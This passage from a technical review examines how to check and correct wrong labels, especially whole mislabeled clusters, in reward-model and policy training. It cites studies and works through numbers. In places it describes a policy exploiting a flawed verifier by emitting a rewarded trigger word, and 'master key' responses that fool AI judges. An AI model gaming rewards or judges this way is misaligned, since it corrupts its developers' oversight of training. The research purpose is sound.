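Developers who label by cluster can spend some of the time they save on checking the labels. Each kind of check finds some mistakes and misses others, so the choice of checks matters as much as the number. Gupta and Joshi report a related gap in research on verifiers, where researchers tested most remedies against only one kind of error.

| Check | Misjudged cluster | Mixed cluster | Single boundary case |
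|---|---|---|---|
| More people judge the cluster | Helps if their mistakes are independent | No help | No help |
| Someone reads random members | Helps if the reader knows the right answer | Helps if the minority is large enough | Usually misses it |
| Someone reads members near the edge | Helps if the reader knows the right answer | Helps only if the minority is near the edge | Helps |
| The developers split the cluster | No help | Helps if the parts are purer | Sometimes helps |

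At the earlier estimate of six minutes per response, grouping cuts the shop's labeling time from 100 hours to 10. It still saves time overall if the extra checks take less than 90 hours.

### Asking more people

Suppose three people judge each cluster, each has an independent 10% chance of a mistake, and the majority decides. The label is wrong if two or three of them are wrong:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

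The error rate falls from 10% to 2.8%, and five judges would bring it down to 0.9%.

The gain is smaller if the judges share a bias. Suppose each judge is still wrong 10% of the time, but an outdated copy of the refund policy misleads all three on 5% of clusters. If the rest of their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong 5.8% of the time, and adding judges who use the same outdated copy can't bring that below 5%. AI panels have a similar limit. In Kohli's study, going beyond five judges added almost nothing, and the panels leveled off at 2.3 to 3.1 effective votes, depending on the dataset.

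Repeated judgments don't correct the errors in a mixed cluster. Three careful people would all approve the cluster with forty store-credit offers and ten refund promises, leaving ten labels wrong.

Three judges who each read five responses per cluster would take 30 hours in total. Developers can get the same labels in about 22 hours by calling the third judge only when the first two disagree, which happens 18% of the time if their mistakes are independent. Ten judges would take 100 hours, and in that time one person could read every response, which would also fix the mixed clusters.

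### Auditing random members

An audit checks individual members of a cluster against the cluster's label. Like the samples in the PLAL procedure, it can miss a minority. If the minority's share of a large cluster is q, the chance that k random readings all miss it is

(1 − q)^k

With q at 10%, this is 59% for five readings and 35% for ten, and it first drops below 5% at 29. As a rule of thumb, getting below 5% takes about 3/q readings.

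The formula slightly overstates the work for small clusters, because each reading leaves fewer members unread. In a cluster of 50 with five bad responses, 22 readings are enough, so all 20 clusters take 440 readings, or 44 hours. Finding a smaller minority takes nearly as long as not grouping at all. With two bad responses in 50, the audit needs 39 readings per cluster, or 78 hours for all 20. Large clusters require reading a much smaller share of the responses, since 29 readings are under 1% of a cluster of 5,000.

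A misjudged pure cluster is far easier to catch because all its labels are wrong, so an auditor who knows the refund rule needs to read only one response. Reading one response per cluster would take two hours in total, so this is probably the most useful check here for the time it takes. It fails only if the auditor makes the same mistake as the labeler.

### Random checks and edge checks

Reviewers can find boundary cases faster by checking near the edge of a cluster than by checking at random. Suppose a cluster of 50 has five bad responses, and four of them are among the ten members nearest the edge. A reviewer who reads those ten finds four bad responses. A reviewer who reads ten random members finds one on average and has a 31% chance of finding none.

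But the edge readings give a misleading estimate of the cluster's purity. Four of the ten responses were bad, which suggests a purity of 60%, but the cluster's actual purity is 90%. Developers who relied on that estimate would split or discard clusters that were mostly fine. Edge checks can also make a cluster look too pure if the bad responses are spread through its middle, as the refund promises in the mixed cluster may be.

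Developers can combine edge checks with random checks by weighting the errors they find. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) divides each observed error by the probability of checking that item. Suppose a group has four bad responses among its ten edge members and one among the other 40, and someone reads all ten edge members and a random ten of the others. Each edge error counts once, and the inner error counts four times because it had a one in four chance of being checked. The estimate is four bad responses if the audit misses the inner error and eight if it finds it. Over many audits, the estimates average five, the true number. The method requires every member to have some chance of being checked, so edge checks alone can't produce an unbiased estimate.

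### Splitting clusters and leaving members unlabeled

An audit that finds disagreement should lead to some action. The hierarchical methods described earlier split such clusters and come with guarantees. A simple version for a small project could work like this:

1. Read five random members of the cluster and label each one.
2. If two labels differ, ask a second person to read the response that stands out.
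3. If the labels now agree, apply the label to the whole cluster. Otherwise, split the cluster in two and audit each part.
4. If a part has fewer than 15 members and its labels still disagree, read all of them or leave the unread ones unlabeled.

The second reading matters because readers make mistakes. If a reader makes independent mistakes 10% of the time, five readings from a pure cluster all agree only 59% of the time, so 41% of pure clusters would be split unnecessarily. Ignoring a single dissenting label would reduce this to 8%, but the mixed cluster would then pass the audit 74% of the time instead of 31%.

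Suppose the audit catches the mixed cluster, and the algorithm splits it into two parts. The first has 38 store-credit offers, and the second has ten refund promises and two store-credit offers. The person reads five responses from the first part, which all agree, and up to 12 from the second. Including the first audit, that makes up to 22 readings, plus any second opinions, compared with 50 for reading the whole cluster. The saving disappears if the algorithm can't separate the two kinds of response and keeps producing smaller mixed groups.

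Leaving the 12 uncertain responses unlabeled takes less work and prevents wrong labels, but the reward model must then score them without labels to learn from. If they resemble the approved store-credit offers, the model may still give refund promises high scores. Leaving responses unlabeled is therefore safest when other clusters contain correctly labeled examples of the same mistake.

### Letting a model label the easy cases

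Threshold-based automatic labeling turns abstention into a full labeling system. A model labels the items on which it is confident, and people label others. Vishwakarma, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Threshold-based Auto-labeling*, studied a version based on commercial systems. In each round:

1. A model trains on the human labels collected so far.
2. The program tests the model on a separate random sample with human labels, called validation data. It finds the lowest confidence threshold at which the estimated error, usually with a safety margin, stays within a chosen limit.
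3. The model labels every item above that threshold, and the program removes those items from the pool.
4. People label some of the remaining items, and the next round begins.

Even a poor model can label some items reliably. In one test, the two classes formed concentric circles, which no straight line can separate. Any single linear model was wrong about half the time, yet the system labeled almost all the points with less than 1% error by handling a different region in each round.

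The random checks in the second step determine whether the labels are trustworthy. On artificial data with an error limit of 1%, the system's error rate was 3.1% with 100 validation labels and 0.5% with 2,000. Vishwakarma and colleagues prove that the number of validation labels needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the tolerated excess error, so halving that excess takes about four times as many labels.

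In a test on 20,000 movie reviews, people supplied 500 training labels and 1,000 validation labels. With a safety margin, the system labeled 70% of the reviews and got 1.6% of those wrong, under the 5% limit. It needed far more human labels for small photographs in 200 classes, even with a 10% error limit. With 10,000 training labels and 10,000 validation labels, it labeled 32% of the images with 9.0% error. Without the safety margin, it labeled 44%, but the error rate rose to 13.4%. It labeled no images when it had only 2,000 validation labels.

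### When confidence is misleading

The system saves little human work if the model is as confident in its mistakes as in its correct answers. In *Pearls from Pebbles*, Vishwakarma, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran one round on CIFAR-10 with a 5% error limit and a model that was right 55% of the time. When the system measured confidence by the probability the model assigned to its own answer, it labeled only 2.9% of the images, and 10% of those labels were wrong. Temperature scaling, a common correction that rescales all the model's scores by one number, raised the share of images labeled to 4.9% and the error rate to 14%.

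The researchers then used some of the human-labeled validation data to train a small network to tell the model's correct answers from its mistakes. With this learned confidence, the system labeled 50% of the images with 3.4% error. The table shows results from complete runs of several rounds, again with a limit of 5%. Each cell gives the error rate among automatic labels, then the share of items labeled.

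| Dataset | Model's own probability | Temperature scaling | Learned confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 4.1%, 85% | 7.8%, 94% | 4.2%, 96% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 4.8%, 14% | 7.3%, 23% | 3.0%, 79% |
| News posts (20 Newsgroups) | 6.0%, 48% | 9.7%, 61% | 2.5%, 81% |
| Photographs in 200 classes | 11.1%, 33% | 16.3%, 37% | 1.4%, 59% |

Of the three, only learned confidence stayed within the limit on every dataset. But the CIFAR-10 run had a budget of 20,000 human labels, including those for validation and tuning, which is half as many as it would take to label the whole pool of 40,000 images by hand.

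More recent methods set the threshold with a statistical guarantee. Candès and colleagues use random expert checks to calculate an upper bound on the error at each threshold, then choose a threshold so that, with 95% probability, at most 5% of the final dataset is wrong. They tested this on three text tasks labeled by GPT-4o, a language model released in 2024. Asking an expert whenever the model reported at least 10% uncertainty exceeded the 5% limit on two tasks, with error rates of 7% and 10%. A 5% cutoff kept errors to about 1% or less, but on one task it saved only 3% of the expert labels. The new method met the limit on all three tasks and saved 14% to 28% of the expert labels, and it saved 60% on a large set of photographs.

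Clusters can help here even when their members don't share labels. For news articles, Candès and colleagues sorted the sources into five groups by political leaning and corrected the model's confidence separately for each group. This raised the saving from 13.7% to 16.7%. Without such a correction, experts check the wrong items when a model is confidently wrong about one group and needlessly unsure about another.

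*Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that limits the expected error among automatically accepted labels, rather than across the whole dataset. The method uses a small human-labeled sample to find some of the model's mistakes. If the model was more uncertain on nearly all of those mistakes than on a new item, its label for the new item is probably right. On difficult mathematics problems with a target error of 5%, 4.7% of the accepted labels were wrong, compared with 11.3% for an existing method.

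These guarantees would not rule out a misjudged cluster. If 5% of the shop's 1,000 labels may be wrong, all 50 errors could be in one cluster of refund promises. The guarantees also assume that the experts' labels are correct and that the checked sample resembles the items the model will label. Developers therefore need a new sample once policy training changes the outputs. *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review* (2026) addresses a related problem in pathology, where an AI model proposes labels for cells as a pathologist moves across a slide. The method aims to accept some of these labels without review while controlling the long-run error rate.

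### Buying correct labels where they matter most

A wrong label does more damage on some outputs than on others, so developers can choose which outputs to check by how much damage a wrong label would do instead of by how uncertain the model is. Chaudhari and Thomas (2025) found in *Which Rewards Matter?* that carefully selecting which samples get reward labels can produce near-optimal policies with far fewer labels.

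Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, tested this on test-time reinforcement learning, where the policy's majority answer labels all its outputs to a problem. They bought correct answers for 20% of the problems. To measure how much a correct answer would change training, they computed each output's GRPO advantage under the majority label and under the correct one, then took the distance between the two lists:

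gap = √(sum of squared differences between the advantages)

Suppose the correct answer is 20, and a policy's eight outputs give 12 four times, 20 three times, and another answer once. The majority label, 12, gives each 12 an advantage of +1 and every other output −1. The correct label gives each 20 an advantage of +1.29 and every other output −0.77. The Euclidean distance between the two sets of advantages is 5.3, close to the maximum of 5.7, because the majority label gives a negative advantage to the correct answer, which the policy often produces. If none of the eight outputs were correct, the correct label would make every advantage zero and the distance would be only 2.8.

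In a first test, all the selection methods chose only among problems with wrong majority labels. Correcting the problems with the largest gaps largely prevented collapse. Choosing at random, by the most varied answers, or by the lowest output probability under the policy did not. The number of wrong labels people correct is therefore a poor guide to how much the correction helps.

Computing the gap requires the correct answer, so this selection is impossible in practice. Wang and colleagues trained two small classifiers to replace this selection, using signals such as the spread of answers and the length of the outputs. One predicts whether the majority answer is right, and the other predicts the gap. For the two larger models, the method keeps the 25% of problems with the most reliable majority labels, obtains correct answers for 20%, and drops the remaining 55%. The table shows average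 scores on six mathematics tests.

| Labels used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.9 | 14.7 | 25.4 |
| Majority labels only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| 20% correct, chosen at random | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| 20% correct, chosen by the true gap | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| 20% correct, chosen by classifiers, with unreliable problems dropped | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
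| All correct | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Random checks were barely better than majority labels, and choosing checks by the true gap helped only the two larger models. The classifiers did better than the true gap, and much of the improvement probably came from dropping unreliable problems, while the other methods kept training on wrong majority labels. In a separate comparison, the random, uncertainty-based and true-gap methods all improved when they trained only on the labels from the extra checks.

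The training set has 17,398 problems, so 20% is about 3,500 correct answers for each pass through the data. With the smallest model, the method matched training on all the correct answers when it used 40% of them, which saves more than half the labels. All the problems were in mathematics and logic, where a supplied answer is nearly always right, while a human judgment of a chatbot response is less certain.

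For cluster labels, the closest equivalent would be to check approved clusters that the policy produces often or that the reward model scores highly, because mistaken approvals there would have the largest effect on training. Nobody has tested this, but three careful readings from each of the top five clusters would take only an hour and a half.

### Alternating with a trusted verifier

The checks so far happen before or while labels enter the training data. Egashira and colleagues tested one during policy training, replacing the flawed verifier with the accurate one at regular intervals.

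Using the accurate verifier once every ten steps was mostly enough to keep training from plateauing, though progress was still delayed. The policy that earned rewards for the word "python" still collapsed, but slightly more slowly. Using the accurate verifier every second step prevented that collapse.

In most cases, the policy kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The flawed verifier then rewarded every output, so its steps had no effect, and the policy learned only from the accurate steps. A reward model would be harder to neutralize, because even small differences in its scores produce advantages.

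People could not supply this many checks for chatbot responses. Training lasted 500 steps with 256 outputs each, so checking every output at every tenth step would take 12,800 human judgments, and doing so at every second step would take 64,000. At six minutes per judgment, that is 1,280 or 6,400 hours, far more than the 90 hours that grouping saved. Robot clips take four seconds to judge, so the same numbers of checks would take about 14 or 71 hours.

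Spreading the same number of checks over all the steps may work better. If people checked a random half of the outputs at every step and corrected the rewards, a wrong answer containing "python" would earn a reward half the time. In the earlier test of inconsistent errors, that was too rare for the policy to exploit. Checking half would also take 64,000 judgments. Checking a fifth would take 25,600 and match the 80% version of that test, which avoided a complete collapse. For text, finding the wrong cluster label before training begins would take much less work.

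## Tests of training methods that allow for wrong labels

When a wrong label gets past every check, the training method may still limit the damage. Each method relies on an assumption about where errors occur, usually that they affect each label independently. Labeling by cluster violates that assumption, because 50 similar outputs can all get the same wrong label.

### Correcting for a known error rate

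Suppose a verifier rewards 10% of bad outputs and rejects 30% of good ones. Good outputs then receive an average reward of 0.7 and bad ones 0.1, instead of the 1 and 0 they would receive from a perfect verifier. The difference between these averages, J, is 0.6.

A *backward correction* restores the right averages by rescaling each reward. If r is the recorded reward (0 or 1) and f is the false-positive rate, then

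corrected reward = (r − f) / J

An accepted output gets a reward of 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, and a rejected one gets −0.1/0.6 = −0.17. Good outputs now get an average reward of 1, and bad ones get an average of 0. Individual rewards are still wrong as often as before. The two corrected values are 1/J apart, so the rewards become very noisy when J is small.

A *forward correction* leaves the label errors in the data and accounts for them in the training formula. In policy training, one version gives accepted outputs a reward equal to the false-negative rate and gives rejected outputs that rate minus 1. In the example, these rewards are 0.3 and −0.7, so good outputs average 0 and bad ones average −0.6. The difference between the averages is still J, but developers don't need to know the false-positive rate to set the rewards.

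Both corrections only shift or stretch the rewards. GRPO's advantage formula would cancel such changes, so researchers apply the corrections after that step.

Gupta and Joshi report two sets of results. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimated the false-negative rate during training by sending about 10% of rejected answers to a small second verifier. When a rule-based verifier rejected right answers because of their format, the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With the natural errors of real verifiers, it added only 1.2 to 2.8 points. *Noise-corrected GRPO* estimated the error rates from a labeled sample and gained up to 6.7 points in mathematics with reward models.

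Reward models can use the same idea. Let p be the model's probability that the recorded winner is truly better, and let e be the rate of random flips. The forward-corrected loss is

loss = −log[(1 − e)p + e(1 − p)]

Christiano and colleagues' allowance for random answers is a correction of this kind, with e = 5%. If the model scores response A two points above B but B is labeled the winner, the ordinary loss has a gradient of 0.88 with respect to the score difference, and a correction with e = 10% reduces it to 0.43. If A leads by five points, the same correction reduces the gradient from 0.99 to 0.05, so the label has almost no effect.

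The robust version of DPO by Chowdhury and colleagues uses a backward correction:

loss = [(1 − e) × loss for the recorded label − e × loss for the opposite label] / (1 − 2e)

Liang and colleagues tested the method with two models and three datasets. With 40% of labels flipped at random, it beat ordinary DPO in all six combinations, by 0.5 to 10.8 points in win rate. With the original labels, it did worse than DPO in all six.

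*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* found smaller gains from forward correction of a reward model. With 20% of labels flipped, the correction reduced the model's average squared error by 2.5% to 7% on three datasets.

### When the average rate hides the errors

Zhu and Kang tested Cai and colleagues' forward correction, using the true error rates, on mathematics problems where half of the listed answers were the model's own mistakes. They also tested four other modified training algorithms. None beat ordinary GRPO by more than two points on every benchmark, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on correct answers.

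The correction also failed on the human errors in the SQL dataset. It did not consistently improve on GRPO, and it made one model's results significantly worse. The trained models were 5.1 to 16.3 points less accurate than models trained on the corrected examples.

This is probably because the errors depended on the question. J is close to 1 where the listed answer is right, and zero or negative where it is wrong. A correction based on the average error rate treats both kinds of question alike, so it can't reverse the rewards where they favor wrong answers.

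A misjudged cluster has the same effect, because every label inside it is wrong while most labels elsewhere are right. In the earlier example of one backward comparison copied to 2,500 pairs, a forward correction with e = 10% would only reduce the six-point gap to 5.9 points. Setting e to 1 for that comparison would fix the problem, but developers who knew which comparison was backward could correct it directly.

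### Giving less weight to suspicious labels

Other methods try to find the wrong labels during training. ROPO, the method from Liang and colleagues, starts with a policy and a set of comparisons and repeats three steps:

1. Train the policy with a loss that gives less weight to labels it strongly contradicts.
2. Rank the comparisons by their loss and discard the highest 20%.
3. For each discarded comparison, generate new responses to the same prompt. Pair each new response with each original one, label the original as better, and add the pair with the lowest loss to the dataset.

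The loss combines the ordinary DPO loss with the probability the model gives to the opposite choice:

loss = 4α/(1 + α)² × (DPO loss + α × probability of the opposite choice)

The main experiments set α to 14. The probability can't exceed 1, so this part of the loss stays bounded even when a label is wrong. The table shows how strongly a label affects training when the model favors the other response.

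| Model's lead for the other response | Weight in DPO | Weight in ROPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 points | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| 5 points | 0.99 | 0.27 |

Liang and colleagues tested ROPO on labels they flipped at random. On a dataset of summaries, flipping 40% of the labels lowered Mistral-7B's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 63.0% to 49.6% when it was trained with DPO, but only from 79.0% to 75.8% with ROPO. In a related test with Llama-2-7B, 60% of the comparisons with the highest ROPO losses had wrong labels, compared with 34% of those with the highest DPO losses, so filtering out high-loss comparisons would discard many correct labels even with ROPO.

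On a dialogue dataset with 40% of the labels flipped, the new loss alone raised the win rate from 82.7% with DPO to 86.3%. Discarding high-loss comparisons raised it further to 88.1%, but adding the new pairs lowered it slightly to 87.7%.

The third step could make a shared error worse. Suppose the policy has learned to favor refund promises. If one of the original responses promises a refund and a new response offers store credit, the pair in which the refund promise is labeled better will have a low loss, so the program is likely to add it.

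### Matching labels to predictions

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* presents SelectiveRM, which trains a reward model on single responses labeled good or bad. Optimal transport is a branch of mathematics that finds the cheapest way to move material from one set of places to another. SelectiveRM uses it to match recorded labels with the model's predictions:

1. Compute an embedding of each response, which stays fixed throughout training, and the reward model's current prediction for it.
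2. Calculate a cost for matching each label with each prediction. The cost is the squared distance between the two responses' embeddings plus the prediction's loss against the label.
3. Find the cheapest way to match a set share of the labels, such as 80% if an estimated 20% are wrong, and leave the rest unmatched.
4. Train the reward model on the matches, then repeat from the second step with its new predictions.

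A wrong label surrounded by correct ones tends to go unmatched, because the predictions for similar responses differ from it and any predictions that agree with it are for very different responses. An unmatched label is left out of that round of training.

The researchers tested SelectiveRM with labels flipped at set rates from 5% to 20%. At 20%, it reduced the average squared error from 0.083 to 0.063 on the HelpSteer dataset and from 0.089 to 0.057 on PKU-SafeRLHF. Leaving labels unmatched produced most of the improvement. A version that left labels unmatched but didn't use the embeddings reached 0.065 on HelpSteer and 0.062 on PKU-SafeRLHF.

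The better reward model also helped in policy training, though some gains were small. Qwen2.5-7B's safety score on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, rose from 0.727 to 0.745. On a separate test of toxic requests, it rose from 0.217 to 0.268.

SelectiveRM relies on correct labels being more consistent than wrong ones with the labels of similar responses. The researchers warn that this may fail when errors imitate the patterns of correct data. That could happen in a misjudged cluster, where the labels are perfectly consistent with each other.

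### How a flipped cluster gets through a filter

Suppose a filter keeps the labels with the lowest loss, and the reward model can't tell the 50 responses in a pure cluster apart. The model's predicted probability of "good" then equals the share of labels that are "good". The table shows the loss on each label.

| Wrong labels in the cluster | Loss on each wrong label | Loss on each right label |
|---|---|---|
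| 5 | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| 30 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| 50 | almost 0 | no right labels |

The filter works as long as most of the labels are correct. Once most are wrong, it discards the correct ones first, and it keeps a cluster in which every label is flipped.

Requiring the filter to discard a fixed share of the data can then cause further harm. Suppose 100 of the shop's 1,000 labels are wrong, all in two clusters, and developers set the filter to discard 10% of the data. If the filter keeps both clusters, it must discard 100 correct labels. Any correct labels on refund promises in other clusters would be among the first to go because they contradict what the model has learned, even though they are the best evidence of the mistake.

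The filter is more likely to work early in training, especially if earlier training on other data has already taught the reward model to give sensible scores. Developers could also train a model on some of the clusters and use it to test the labels on the others. They would need to keep each cluster together, because a random split of the responses would put the same mistake in both parts. The test would still fail if no other cluster contained useful evidence about refunds.

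### Learning from neighbors

Iscen, Valmadre and colleagues (2022), in *Learning with Neighbor Consistency for Noisy Labels*, build a form of label propagation into training. Their loss has two parts:

loss = (1 − α) × label loss + α × neighbor loss

The neighbor loss measures how far the prediction for an image is from the average of the predictions for similar images in the same training batch, weighted by similarity. In tuning experiments with wrong labels, the best α was 0.9, which gives the neighbors far more influence than the recorded labels.

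The tests used only image data. On a set of photographs with 20% of labels wrong at random, the method raised accuracy from 63.4% to 67.8%. A model trained only on the correctly labeled images reached 70.4%.

Iscen and colleagues also tested more realistic errors, replacing some images in each class with wrong results from an image search. At a 40% error rate, accuracy rose from 63.0% to 64.6%, almost as high as training on only the correct images (64.8%). But the model still assigned high confidence to some wrong labels. They attribute this to correlated errors, because the mislabeled images often resembled the class they were in.

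The method assumes that errors are "sufficiently weak or unstructured" for nearby correct labels to outweigh them. Like ordinary label propagation, it could fix a single response placed in the wrong cluster but would not fix a cluster that was given the wrong label.

### Using judgments from outside the dataset

Reward models trained on other data may notice a misjudged cluster that an internal filter would accept. Yeh and colleagues used their panel of eight such models to clean HH-RLHF. They call their method source-aware cleaning, where "source" means the cause of an unreliable label. It has three rules:

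- If all eight models disagree with a label, flip it, because most of these labels seem to be mistakes.
- If only one to three models agree with a label about harmlessness, remove the comparison, because both responses are often bad.
- Keep every other comparison, including those where people may simply have different tastes.

The researchers trained Llama-3-8B on the cleaned data with DPO and compared it with a copy trained on the original data. GPT-4o judged that the model trained on cleaned data won or tied on 77% of 100 prompts. With three other training algorithms, the figure was 71% to 73%.

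Cleaning the labels with models trained on HH-RLHF itself worked significantly less well. Those models may have learned the dataset's errors, but that method also used a different rule to choose which labels to change.

Source-aware cleaning could correct a whole misjudged cluster if the outside models detect the mistake. They probably would if the labeler had approved insults, but they do not have the shop's refund rule and might also rate a warm promise of a full refund higher. Adding the rule to their prompt might help. Developers could also combine the models' votes across each cluster and have a person recheck any cluster where most votes oppose its label.

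Several judges can still share a bias. Confounder-aware aggregation, the approach behind CARE (2026), tries to separate a response's quality from other features that affect several judges' scores, such as length. Gupta and Joshi report that this approach beat majority voting on most benchmarks. It also neutralized two "master keys", which are short, empty responses that AI judges wrongly approve.

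The survey contrasts this with Kohli's study of nine judges, in which reweighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy. The difference may depend on whether the shared bias leaves a pattern the method can detect. Neither study tested its methods in reinforcement learning.

### Replacing answers instead of training on preferences

Human comparisons can also improve a dataset directly. In iterative label refinement, people or models compare the example answers in a dataset with new ones, and the better answers remain. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, repeat five steps:

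1. Split the prompts and their example answers into two halves.
2. Train one model on each half.
3. Have each model write new answers to the prompts in the other half.
4. Ask a person or a small model to compare each new answer with the existing one.
5. Replace existing answers that lose, up to a limit of 15% of the dataset in most experiments, starting with the most confident choices.

A new model then trains from scratch on the updated answers. Splitting the data matters because a model that answered its own training prompts would tend to repeat the mistakes in its examples.

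Small language models first wrote flawed examples and made unreliable comparisons for larger models. In four settings covering mathematics, SQL and safe instruction following, refinement improved the larger models more than DPO did. DPO improved them little or not at all, and sometimes made them worse.

DPO's penalty for moving away from the starting model seemed to involve a tradeoff. With a weak penalty, the model learned the errors in the comparisons. A strong penalty prevented this but also kept the model from unlearning mistakes in its original examples. DPO improved the model when the comparisons were always correct.

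The comparisons were essential to refinement too. When the researchers replaced answers without comparing them, performance fell.

They then ran a trial with human workers, who had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 example answers and 30 to 60 seconds to make each comparison. Over two rounds, refinement improved the model quickly and steadily, while DPO either leveled off after early gains or improved slowly, depending on the penalty. But the results most resembled the simulations with accurate comparisons, so the workers' comparisons may have been fairly reliable despite the time limit.

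Refinement improves the answers overall if people choose the better answer more than half the time. It could correct a careless cluster judgment, because someone compares the answers again, one pair at a time. But a person who still misremembers the refund rule would replace store-credit offers with refund promises, and if that person is confident, those replacements would be among the first made. Ye and colleagues did not compare refinement with training that uses a separate reward model, so its advantage over full RLHF is uncertain.

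### Treating a cluster judgment as one piece of evidence

The remaining methods use the record of which labels came from the same judgment. *Cluster-level weighting* extends the earlier idea of giving each label in a cluster of 50 a weight of 1/50 to errors that are only partly shared. Each label in a cluster of m then counts for

weight = 1 / (1 + (m − 1)r)

where r is the correlation between errors in the same cluster. If errors are fully shared, the 2,500 pairs from one comparison of two clusters together count as one comparison.

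In the earlier policy-training example, weighting would limit refund promises to 7% of responses instead of 96%. But it also makes the reward model as unsure about correct judgments as about wrong ones. The model would give the preferred cluster only a 60% chance of being better, even if the labeler is right 90% of the time.

Developers could choose a weight that makes the model's confidence match the labeler's accuracy. With the same penalty on large score gaps, a 90% probability requires a gap of 2.2 points, and the 2,500 pairs would need a total weight of about 22. Wrong judgments would then influence the scores as much as right ones, so the labeler's accuracy still limits how much developers should trust the scores.

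A *cluster-level error term* goes further by allowing for the possibility that a whole judgment is backward. Let p be the reward model's probability that the chosen cluster is truly better, based on the clusters' average scores, and let e be the chance that the labeler misjudges a comparison. The training loss has one term for the whole judgment:

loss = −log[(1 − e)p + e(1 − p)]

This is the forward correction again, but it applies once per judgment instead of once per pair. The model can also estimate the chance that a particular judgment is wrong:

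P(wrong) = e(1 − p) / [(1 − e)p + e(1 − p)]

Suppose e is 10%, and a labeler ranks refund promises above store-credit offers. If other judgments have already trained the model to score store-credit offers three points higher, the chance that the labeler's ranking is wrong is 69%. If the model scores the two equally, p is 50% and the chance stays at 10%.

The error term can therefore help when a labeler makes one careless ranking and several others contradict it, but not when the labeler ranks refund promises too high every time, because the model will learn from those rankings that refund promises are better. To represent a mistaken belief, the method would need an error term shared by all of that person's judgments about refunds. Estimating that term would take some correct labels or a second labeler who knows the rule.

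None of the experiments above tests either method on reward models with flipped clusters. Kompatscher and colleagues' decision to sample fewer pairs per judgment is the closest evidence on weighting, but it is indirect. Gupta and Joshi's survey sorts remedies for verifier errors into ten families, none of which is an error term for a whole cluster. It also lists how correlated errors interact with group size as an open problem.

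The last column of the table is inference from how each method works.

| Method | Assumption about errors | Errors in the tests | Expected result on a flipped cluster (inference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward or backward correction | Known average rates apply to every label | Random flips, rejected formats, models' own mistakes, human SQL errors | Barely reduces the error |
| ROPO | Random flips affect fewer than half of labels | Random flips of 20% and 40% | Usually keeps the cluster and may add similar errors |
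| SelectiveRM | Wrong labels conflict with those of similar responses | Flips at set rates of 5% to 20% | Usually keeps the cluster |
| Neighbor consistency | Nearby correct labels outweigh wrong ones | Random errors and wrong image-search results | Keeps the error, but may fix a single misplaced response |
| Source-aware cleaning | Unanimous outside models are usually right | Natural errors in HH-RLHF | Corrects the cluster if the outside models recognize the mistake |
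| Confounder-aware aggregation | Shared biases leave a pattern in judges' scores | Judge benchmarks and master keys | No help with one judge, possible help with several |
| Iterative label refinement | Comparisons are right more than half the time | Mistakes by small models and hurried people | May correct a careless mistake, but spreads a mistaken belief |
| Cluster-level weighting | Labels in a cluster share errors | Indirect evidence from sampling pairs | Reduces confidence, but not the direction of the error |
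| Cluster-level error term | A whole judgment can be wrong | Not part of these experiments | Reduces the error if other judgments contradict it |
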